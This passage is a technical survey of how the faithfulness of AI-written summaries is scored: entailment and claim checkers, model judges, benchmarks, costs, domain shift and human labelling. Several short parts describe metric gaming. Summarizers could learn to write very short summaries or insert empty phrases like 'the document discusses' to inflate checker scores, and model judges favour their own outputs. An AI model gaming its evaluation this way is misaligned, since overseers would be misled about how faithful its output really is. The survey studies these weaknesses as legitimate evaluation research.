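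In Laban and colleagues' own results, the benefit of comparing sentence pairs depends on the entailment model, though they call such pairs crucial. With a model trained on the standard MNLI dataset, the simple method scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on a second dataset, it scored 72.1% on both, and its best score was 73.1%, when it compared each summary sentence with the whole document. Better training data seems to have solved much of the problem that the splitting was meant to solve.

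More recent work applies entailment before the summary is finished. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to judge whether a source supports an incomplete sentence. It counts a fragment as supported if some sensible completion would be supported. As a summarizer writes, the system lowers the probability of tokens that would make the text unsupported, such as "Jeremy" where the source has "Nicky". With this guidance, a three-billion-parameter Llama model was as faithful as an eight-billion-parameter one and used half the memory. Judging fragments is hard, though. On real model output, the entailment model's F1 score for finding unsupported fragments was 47.6, compared with 33.3 for MiniCheck, which was trained on complete claims.

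### Asking questions

QAGS, a method from 2020, checks whether the source and the summary give the same answers to the same questions:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions to which they could be the answers.
2. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The program measures the word overlap between each pair of answers and averages the results.

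For the near copy, one question might be "How long did the patient spend in hospital?" The answers, "nine days" and "three days", contradict each other but get partial credit because they share a word. For the paraphrase, "What kept Mrs Hill on a ward?" could get "a lung infection" from the summary and "pneumonia" from the source. These answers agree in meaning but score zero because they share no words. Comparing answers by word overlap therefore has the same main weakness as ROUGE, though a better way of matching answers can reduce it.

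The method can fail in more ways than entailment can, since a bad question or a wrong answer also lowers the score. In the comparison by Laban and colleagues, FEQA, which resembles QAGS, had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%. QuestEval, which also uses questions based on the source, reached 69.4%. Both scored below SummaC overall, though QuestEval did better than SummaC on one of the six collections. An advantage of the question format is that readers can see from a wrong answer which detail to check.

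### Checking claim by claim

FActScore (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. If $A$ is the list of facts,

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } A}{|A|}$$

FActScore usually checks biographies against Wikipedia, but the same calculation works for checking a summary against its source. A model might split the near copy into four facts: the patient spent nine days in hospital, she had pneumonia, she went home, and she had antibiotics. The source supports three of them, so the score is 0.75. If the model also lists "the patient was in hospital" as a fact, the score rises to 0.8, although the summary hasn't changed. The score also gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong weekday.

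Checking each fact separately takes many calls to a model. *MiniCheck* (2024) notes that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words has 26 to 41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. The paper introduces a small model, also called MiniCheck, that checks a whole sentence at once.

To check a summary sentence against its source document, the model has to consider every fact in the sentence and combine information from different parts of the document. One example is the claim that airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". In the source, an interview, the expert disagrees only about labour and accepts that airlines can't control the weather. One of the claim's four atomic facts is unsupported.

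Human-labelled errors of this kind are scarce, so the researchers had GPT models create training examples:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which becomes an example of support.
4. GPT-4 writes another version that leaves out one of the sentences. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this becomes an example of missing support.

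A second procedure starts from real documents and removes their sentences one at a time. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best model trained on these examples has 770 million parameters and scored within a point of GPT-4 on the paper's benchmark.

The researchers also tested whether splitting sentences into atomic facts helps. GPT-4's balanced accuracy barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost doubled. The best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting is therefore hard to justify if the only aim is to judge the sentence as a whole, but it can still be worth the cost for a hospital that needs to know which part is wrong.

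### Model judges

A model judge is a language model with instructions for grading text. G-Eval (2023) made this into a fairly standard procedure:

1. The prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as consistency with the source, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge first writes out a list of evaluation steps for that criterion.
3. It then receives the source, the summary and these steps, and fills in a score.
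4. The program averages the possible scores $s$, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the final score is the probability-weighted average, 4.2. Without the weighting, many summaries would tie at 4. The method needs no reference summary, and evaluators can assess another quality, such as clarity, by rewriting the criterion.

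Malin and colleagues tested two ways of using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge. In one, the model gives a rating on a scale. In the other, it answers yes or no, and the result is adjusted by the model's confidence. On short answers to questions, the ratings had a correlation of 0.815 with human scores. That is high, but the human sample contained only 100 judgements, and the judge had the correct answers, which makes the task different from checking a summary without them.

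Model judges often accept too much. Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were overconfident in calling text faithful. In a small test, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) applied six detection methods to 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including the model judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The answers were not summaries, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in summarization, but a few dozen labelled examples would have been enough to reveal the problem in advance.

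In 2026, several companies released what they call decision models, which answer fixed-choice questions with probabilities instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines two of these with a general-purpose frontier model. The system splits a claim into parts and queries the models about each part and about the whole claim. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies the odds by a factor for each answer. If an answer is four times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one, even odds become four to one, or an 80% probability. The system caps these factors so that no single answer can determine the result, and it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. It saves every answer so that a reviewer can trace how it reached the result.

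### Testing the scorers

Meta-evaluation compares a scoring method with human labels. The result depends on whether the comparison is between systems or between individual summaries. Suppose people and a program both rate summaries of three documents by systems A and B:

| Document | People, A | People, B | Program, A | Program, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
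| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The program's average scores match the human averages exactly, so agreement per system is perfect. But for documents 1 and 2, the program gives the worse summary the higher score. It could therefore help a hospital decide which system to buy, but not which of today's summaries to check by hand. Agreement per system is usually higher than agreement per summary because averaging over many summaries cancels random errors, though it doesn't cancel a consistent bias toward one system's style.

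When the human labels are just "supported" or "unsupported", researchers often use balanced accuracy. This is the average of two rates, the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported and accepted}}{\text{all supported}} + \frac{\text{unsupported and caught}}{\text{all unsupported}}\right)$$

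The news summaries in AggreFact-CNN, a set that Hobbs and Hinson use, show why balanced accuracy is better than plain accuracy. The set has 501 supported summaries and 57 unsupported ones, so a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. GauntletScore accepts 476 of the supported summaries and catches 33 of the unsupported ones. One of its decision models on its own accepts 488 and catches 21. Both are right on 509 of 558 summaries, or 91%, but GauntletScore's balanced accuracy is 76.5% and the single model's is 67.1%. GauntletScore is therefore more useful for finding errors.

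Researchers have merged many labelled datasets into collections for this purpose. TRUE (2022) converts the annotations in 11 datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact checking and paraphrasing to yes-or-no labels. It uses AUROC to measure agreement on individual texts, so evaluators don't have to choose a cut-off for each method.

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets that focuses on text written by recent models. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The collection began with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Two of the eleven contain summaries of news articles, and two contain summaries of interviews or meetings. Most of the others contain answers to questions. The test set now has 29,320 claims.

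The overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. The largest, RAGTruth, has 16,371 claims and the smallest, WiCE, has 358, so a claim in WiCE affects the average about 46 times as much as one in RAGTruth. A checker must use the same cut-off for every dataset.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

*HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on another small checker, reports an October 2025 score for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The most recent scores come from Hobbs and Hinson, who last checked the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026. The best published average there was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their own system.

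| Date | Checker | Average of all datasets | Average of the four summary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% (ten datasets) | 73.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 75.3% (ten datasets) | 73.6% |
| October 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 74.9% |
| November 2026 | nimble-v4-max | 79.45% | 75.5% |
| November 2026 | GauntletScore | 79.51% | 76.6% |

Language models improved greatly between April 2024 and November 2026, but the average score on the four summary datasets rose by only two or three points. The overall average exaggerates the improvement because it includes RAGTruth, which was added to the original ten datasets and on which the leading checkers score about 90%. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%. Errors in the human labels may limit how high any checker can score.

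The difference between the two leaders is too small to be meaningful, given GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its code closed, but they took some unusual precautions: they froze the system before the test, ran each test claim once, and released all the verdicts so that others can recompute the score. The labels are public, so any of these models may have learned from them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader test of factuality, keeps some of its prompts private to limit this kind of overfitting.

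Combining several models may add little over using one good model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored within half a point of the whole system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

| Checker, on the sample | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First decision model alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
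| Second decision model alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The decision models are more lenient and miss a third of the unsupported claims. Which kind of error is worse depends on the application, but balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind a model makes more often.

GauntletScore's clearest advantage is on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5%, against 70.1% for the next best published checker. It correctly judged 15 of these summaries that the first decision model alone got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. This fits the results in *MiniCheck*, as splitting a long summary into sentences seems to help, while splitting a sentence into atomic facts mostly doesn't. The evidence is limited because the set has only 57 unsupported summaries. Strict checking also makes GauntletScore reject more supported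 claims. On WiCE, which contains claims from Wikipedia, it accepts only 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the first decision model, and those it rejects are often fair paraphrases.

Even the best of these checkers would raise many false alarms where errors are rare. Across the full test set, GauntletScore accepts an average of 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. Suppose a hospital's summaries contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. At those rates, the checker would catch about 39 of the 50 but also flag about 172 supported claims, so fewer than one in five flagged claims would be unsupported.

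### What the methods cost

ROUGE only counts words, so it takes very little compute, though someone must first write the reference summaries. The other methods run a model at least once per summary, and some run it hundreds of times.

Laban and colleagues measured how many news articles of about 33 sentences each method could process per minute on a single graphics processor. An entailment model that processed the whole document at once got through 6,200. SummaC was slower, at about 430, because it scores every pair of sentences. The two question-answering methods processed 23 and 34.

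*MiniCheck* compares costs on the roughly 13,000 test claims of the original LLM-AggreFact, at 2024 prices:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.24 |
| SummaC | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval, a question-answering method | $1.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | $107 |
| GPT-4, after splitting claims into atomic facts | $212 |

The dollar amounts are out of date, but small checkers still have a large advantage when a service has to check every summary it produces. According to the maintainers of LLM-AggreFact, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. In *Bespoke MiniCheck*, Bespoke Labs reports that its own seven-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck responds in about 200 milliseconds and scores 77.4% on the benchmark.

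Another way to save money is to use an expensive model only for difficult cases. GauntletScore skips its frontier model when both decision models classify a claim as supported with high confidence. It did so for 20% of the test claims and was right on 98.7% of those. The saving is modest, since the other 80% still needed the frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a panel of ten small open models that came within about 2.9 points of a frontier judge at roughly 1/64 of the price.

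### What the scores leave out

None of the summaries of the hospital letter mentions that Mrs Hill is allergic to penicillin. The allergy could be the most important fact in the letter for a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic, but most automatic scores can't detect that it is missing.

A reference-based score can do so only if the reference contains the missing fact, and here it does not. ROUGE even penalizes a summary for including it. If a system reproduces the reference word for word and adds "She is allergic to penicillin", its precision is 14/19 and its recall is 1. Its ROUGE-1 is therefore 0.85, which is lower than the 0.93 for the summary with the wrong number of days.

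Entailment and claim checking test only the statements in a summary, so they can't detect missing facts. Shortening a summary can raise its score. If a system deletes the sentence about the nine days and keeps only "She went home with antibiotics", the summary's SummaC score in the example rises from 0.51 to 0.98, and the source supports all its atomic facts. A summarizer trained to maximize such a score could learn to write very short summaries.

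QAGS has the same problem because its questions come from the summary. QuestEval also generates questions from the source, which could include "What is Mrs Hill allergic to?" But a good summary leaves out most of its source, so QuestEval has an optional component that weights the questions by how much they matter. Laban and colleagues turned it off because it lowered agreement with their human labels. Those labels recorded only whether a summary was consistent with its source, so they couldn't show whether the weighting helped to find serious omissions.

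Model judges are the most flexible, since the rubric can include whether the summary contains everything a doctor needs. The judge must then determine what a doctor needs, which is harder than checking whether the letter supports a given sentence. LLM-AggreFact doesn't measure how well judges detect omissions, such as a missing allergy, because all its labels are about claims that are present.

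## How scoring methods behave on unfamiliar text

Most current scoring methods are themselves trained models, so unfamiliar text can make them less accurate too. For example, a checker trained mostly on news summaries may be less accurate when it scores summaries of hospital letters. It may also be less accurate on the output of a new summarizer, whose mistakes may differ from those in the checker's training data. In both cases, a worse score may reflect a problem with the checker rather than with the summaries.

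### Translation scores on medical text

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) was early to show clearly that translation scoring methods can do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Developers build COMET and similar methods by training a pretrained language model on human ratings of translations. Most of these ratings come from WMT, an annual translation competition that often reuses the same kinds of text, such as news. WMT's organizers had described such methods as robust to different domains after testing them on text much like the text behind the ratings.

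Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 human judgements of translated abstracts from medical papers. The translations came from entrants to a 2021 competition and covered 11 language directions. Linguists with medical experience marked every error and its severity. The researchers then computed Kendall's rank correlation between each automatic score and the human judgements of individual segments, usually sentences.

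| Score | What it relies on | Correlation, WMT text | Correlation, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| TER | Number of edits needed to reach the reference | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| COMET, 2021, first stage of ratings | Human ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET, 2021, both stages of ratings | Human ratings | 0.328 | 0.249 |
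| BLEURT | Human ratings | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| GEMBA | A prompted GPT model | 0.280 | 0.159 |

These correlations also depend on the test set. For example, 72% of the medical segments contain no error, compared with 45% of the WMT segments. To allow for this, Zouhar and colleagues compare each score's correlation with the average correlation of three simple scores (BLEU, TER and a character-based score), which are not trained and so have no familiar domain. COMET with both stages of ratings is 0.186 above this average on WMT text but only 0.081 above it on medical text. The baseline is not fully stable, however, since BLEU's correlation rose on medical text while TER's fell.

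A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the test set the same. Adding 1,000 ratings of medical translations to COMET's training data raised its correlation on medical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Medical translations are therefore not inherently too hard for COMET to score. Training the underlying language model on more medical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, which suggests that COMET mainly lacked medical ratings rather than medical vocabulary.

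Even so, COMET had the highest correlation of any score on medical text, so these results don't justify going back to BLEU. They suggest that COMET's advantage is smaller elsewhere than on news. GEMBA did worse than BLEU on medical text, but the cause is harder to identify because the developer of the GPT model has not published its training data. The study also covers only one unfamiliar domain.

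The problem may be worse for scores that work without a reference translation. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that these scores are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because they depend on scarce human-labelled data.

### Long documents

Checkers of faithfulness face a similar problem when the source is much longer than a news article. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of them on summaries of science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. The sources average between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, which is too long for most of the checkers to process at once. The test therefore works as follows:

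1. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds the sentences around each one, which gives several short passages.
2. The checker scores the summary sentence against each passage, and the program keeps the highest score.
3. The program averages these scores over the whole summary.

The researchers then had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways that were meant to keep it faithful, such as paraphrasing it, simplifying it or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker should give the edited version about the same score. These are some of the average scores for the court judgments:

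| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Made more concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, learned weights | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck, seven billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

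Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38. With a cut-off of 0.5, that drop is enough to turn a typical pass into a fail, even though the facts are the same. AlignScore was much steadier on the stories and scientific papers, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the effect.

The rise in score after copying a source sentence into the summary is less worrying, because it follows from averaging. If a four-sentence summary averages 0.33 and the copied sentence scores 0.8, the new average is 0.42. The share of supported sentences has gone up, but all the summary's original errors remain.

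The negated summaries are supposed to contain logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". Mujahid and colleagues treat the large drops for UniEval and MiniCheck as failures to recognize this equivalence. However, their check with an entailment model found that 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. They reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own even if the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That explanation doesn't fit their example, in which the original summary states that certain programs learn from observations of fluids and the negated version states that they do not.

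Many of the negated summaries were therefore probably unfaithful, and the checkers' lower scores were appropriate. On the scientific papers, MiniCheck's average fell from 0.32 to 0.19 and UniEval's from 0.73 to 0.32, while AlignScore's barely moved, from 0.21 to 0.20. If the edits did reverse the meaning, AlignScore largely failed to detect the change.

Scores also varied a lot between domains. MiniCheck gave the unedited summaries of court judgments an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for stories and 0.32 for scientific papers. Some of this may reflect real differences in faithfulness, but Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels to check this. A hospital that applied one cut-off to different kinds of document would face the same uncertainty.

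The length of the source passages also affects the scores. AlignScore's average for the court judgments was 0.36 when the program compared each summary sentence with single source sentences. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side raised it to 0.64, with no change to the summaries. Mujahid and colleagues count this as an improvement, and legal claims plausibly need more context, but the average would also rise if the checker had only become more lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require summaries labelled as unfaithful.

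### Shallow cues

One reason for this instability is that checkers rely partly on superficial features of the text. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong and confident. All six checkers they tested did worse on the hard summaries.

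This is evidence that the checkers use similar cues, though it probably exaggerates how much. The hard summaries are by definition the ones where those cues mislead, so relying on the cues even slightly will hurt performance. Summaries that people mislabeled would also tend to fall in this group.

A more direct test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with small edits. A checker should score the corrected version higher and ignore harmless changes to the wording. But for most of the checkers, adding a random sentence from the source raised the score about as much as fixing the error did, or more.

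Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with phrases that contain no information. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and settled on "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document, raised scores by about 0.1 to 0.15 on AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck and the version of SummaC with learned weights. This increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models and summaries by much smaller ones. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

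One fair objection is that no normal summary ends this way, so the phrases are themselves unfamiliar input. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these checkers as suitable for any document and summary. The problem also remains for a developer who trains a summarizer to maximize such a score, since the summarizer could well learn to add similar phrases.

### New summarizers

Checkers' reliance on word overlap makes it risky to use them to compare different summarizers. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact. They grouped the claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. The checkers also rejected supported claims more often when the wording was very different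 from the source's.

Faithfulness checkers can underrate a summarizer that paraphrases well and overrate one that copies sentences but changes a number. When a hospital replaces its summarizer, the share of summaries flagged can therefore change even if the new one is just as faithful. The problem also affects older evidence about checkers. Ramprasad and Wallace point out that many labelled collections contain summaries from models that predate modern language models and make different kinds of errors.

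Bias can also depend on the size of the summarizer. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 percentage points for small models but only 0.8 points for large ones. It would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of the large models by about 6.5 points. (This comparison doesn't show whether differences in wording were the cause.)

The effect on rankings is smaller. Godbole and Jia tested whether each checker found a significant difference between two systems exactly when the human labels showed one. On average, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of the pairs and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 20%. But no checker found a significant difference in the opposite direction to the human labels. The checkers are thus better at avoiding complete reversals than at estimating how often a system makes errors.

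### Model judges

A general-purpose model with a grading prompt avoids some of these problems. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, GPT-4o-mini raised its scores for real corrections and was hardly affected by the empty phrases. Its main weakness was sometimes relying on information from its training instead of the source.

One experiment had a judge score summaries of Wikipedia articles and of altered versions that contained a false claim. With the original article, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. With the altered article, where the supported summary was false and the unsupported one true, this rose to about 3%. The judge was still right most of the time, but it could make the same errors as the summarizer. In the FaithConflict experiments, summarizers sometimes replaced a document's false claim with the truth, and a judge with the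 same knowledge may score the corrected summary highly.

The way a judge is asked for its score also makes a large difference. Malin and colleagues tried their two prompts, the rating and the yes-or-no question, on several tasks. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Task | Rating on a scale | Yes or no, with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to questions | 0.815 | 0.729 |
| Answers about a conversation | 0.232 | 0.427 |
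| Summaries of chats, point by point | 0.465 | 0.578 |

The prompt that worked better on short answers was clearly worse on conversations, so an evaluator who chose it from the short-answer results would have chosen badly for chat summaries. When the judge rated all the points of a summary together, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.164 with the human ones. Rating point by point did better, but perhaps partly because people had also given their ratings that way. The exact values are uncertain because the human samples were small and some of the questions about conversations made little sense.

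Other biases appear when a judge compares several outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) is about judges that also process images, but its review of earlier research covers text as well. It cites studies in which reordering the candidates changed the judge's choice, and one in which judges tended to favour longer text. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the order bias. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a longer summary may be more complete.

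Judges also tend to favour their own output, which is known as self-preference. This is difficult to measure because the judge's own output may simply be better. Suppose two companies each make a summarizer and a judge, and both judges rate the same summaries:

| | Summaries by A | Summaries by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Judge B | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Judge A puts summarizer A ahead by 0.5, and judge B puts it ahead by 0.1. Both judges rated the same summaries, so summary quality can't explain the disagreement. But the table doesn't show which judge is biased. If human ratings put A ahead by 0.3, each judge is off by 0.2 in favour of its own company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a crossed design of this kind to study whether judges prefer models from their own family, even when they never rate their own text. It also cites research that uses tasks with verifiable answers, where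 a judge that picks a wrong answer from its own family over a right one is clearly biased.

Self-preference has at least two explanations. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. *Who Judges Matters* reviews other studies that connect self-preference to perplexity. If judges favour text they find probable, they may also penalize a faithful summary just because its style or vocabulary is unusual. That would make them less reliable on unfamiliar text in general.

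Model judges seem to do worse in specialist fields. GEMBA's correlation with human judgements was much lower for medical translations than for WMT text. In Godbole and Jia's tests, GPT-4-turbo's balanced accuracy averaged 76.2% but was only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. MiniCheck did equally badly on ExpertQA, so the data or the labels may be difficult for any checker. There is less evidence on languages other than English. Ramprasad and Wallace focused on English, as did Mujahid and colleagues, so even their favourable results may not hold in other languages.

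### What a weaker checker does to the reported error rate

Suppose 5% of a hospital's summaries are unfaithful, both for ordinary letters and for letters from a new specialist clinic. The checker flags 80% of the unfaithful summaries in both groups (its sensitivity). It correctly accepts 95% of the faithful summaries of ordinary letters (its specificity), but only 85% of those from the clinic because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. For every 1,000 summaries, the results are:

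| | Ordinary letters | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Faithful summaries flagged | 47.5 | 142.5 |
| Share of all summaries flagged | 8.75% | 18.25% |

The flagged share more than doubles, although the summarizer is as faithful as before. Anyone who took this share as the error rate would conclude that the summarizer handles the clinic's letters badly.

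A ten-point difference in specificity is realistic. On LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore's specificity was 24 points lower on the Wikipedia claims than on one of the benchmark's sets of news summaries. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On summaries of interviews, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2.

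If the sensitivity and specificity are known, it is possible to work back to the true rate. The flagged share is the sum of the unfaithful summaries that the checker catches and the faithful ones that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

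For the clinic, this is (0.1825 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.0325/0.65, or 5%. The formula only makes sense if the sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, since otherwise the checker is no better than guessing.

The checker's sensitivity and specificity both have to be measured on the clinic's own letters. If the hospital used the 95% specificity from its ordinary letters, the formula would give 17.7%, which is hardly better than no correction. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the clinic's summaries with their sources, then count how often the checker flags faithful summaries and how often it catches unfaithful ones.

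When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. In a random sample of 200 summaries, about 190 would be faithful, and the estimated specificity would typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points. Using a specificity of 82.5% instead of 85% lowers the estimated error rate from 5% to 1.2%, while using 87.5% raises it to 8.5%. The sensitivity matters much less. It is hard to estimate from the ten or so unfaithful summaries in the sample, but using 60% instead of 80% only raises the estimated error rate from 5% to 7.2%.

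For a single estimate, counting the unfaithful summaries in the random sample is better. With 200 labels, that typically gives an error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with nearly four for the corrected rate. The correction is more useful for monitoring, because the hospital can reuse the same labels every month. If the flagged share rises from 18.25% to 21.5%, the corrected rate rises by 3.25/0.65 = 5 points. Using 82.5% for the specificity would change that only to 5.2 points.

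Another option is to adjust the checker's cut-off until it flags the same share of a labelled sample as people do. Godbole and Jia found that this consistently reduced the bias in estimated error rates, while correcting the rate afterwards also helped, with some caveats. But the adjusted cut-off relies on false alarms and missed errors cancelling out. If the summarizer gets worse, missed errors rise and false alarms fall, so the flagged share will be too low.

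Both monitoring methods depend on the checker's accuracy staying the same. A new summarizer can change the checker's sensitivity and specificity, even for the same clinic, so the hospital needs new labels whenever it switches summarizers.

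## Human evaluation and the reliability of faithfulness labels

Any figure for a checker's accuracy depends on the human labels being right. If an annotator overlooked a wrong number, a checker that catches it is marked wrong. Long or specialist documents are the hardest to label because annotators need more time and knowledge to check them. Automatic checkers also tend to be less reliable on them.

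### Ratings from 1 to 5

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings that many later benchmarks reuse. The procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers picked 100 CNN/DailyMail articles at random and gathered summaries of them by 16 systems.
2. An annotator received an article with a group of its summaries in random order. Each group included the reference summary as a common point of comparison.
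3. The annotator rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance.
4. Five crowd workers and three experts did this for every summary.
5. The experts then went back to summaries on which their scores differed by more than two points. This time they could see each other's scores.

The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned an average of $12 an hour. Of the three experts, two had written academic papers on summarization and one had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

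Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when most summaries are good. Two people who each call 90% of summaries faithful at random will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement among annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

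The crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in their first round to 0.71 in their second. Part of this rise must come from corrected mistakes, but experts who could see their colleagues' scores may also have moved toward them. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical. Having another group of experts rate the disputed summaries independently would have shown which effect was larger.

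The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did at first, but their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. They seem to have given each summary much the same score on all four qualities. One summary contained no factual errors but included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. High agreement within a group doesn't show that the group measured what the researchers wanted.

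Crowd workers can do better than this. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a dataset where the majority vote of three crowd workers closely matched one expert's labels, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected statistic) of 0.86, but the comparison covered only 20 summaries. SummEval's four criteria may be part of the problem. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried the same criteria and found agreement close to zero. It kept only coherence and consistency because its annotators struggled to tell all four apart.

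Ratings can also reflect the raters' taste more than the source document. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. In one condition, the workers did not see the article. In another, they saw it and rated how well each summary covered its important information. The systems' average scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.93, and both sets strongly favoured longer summaries.

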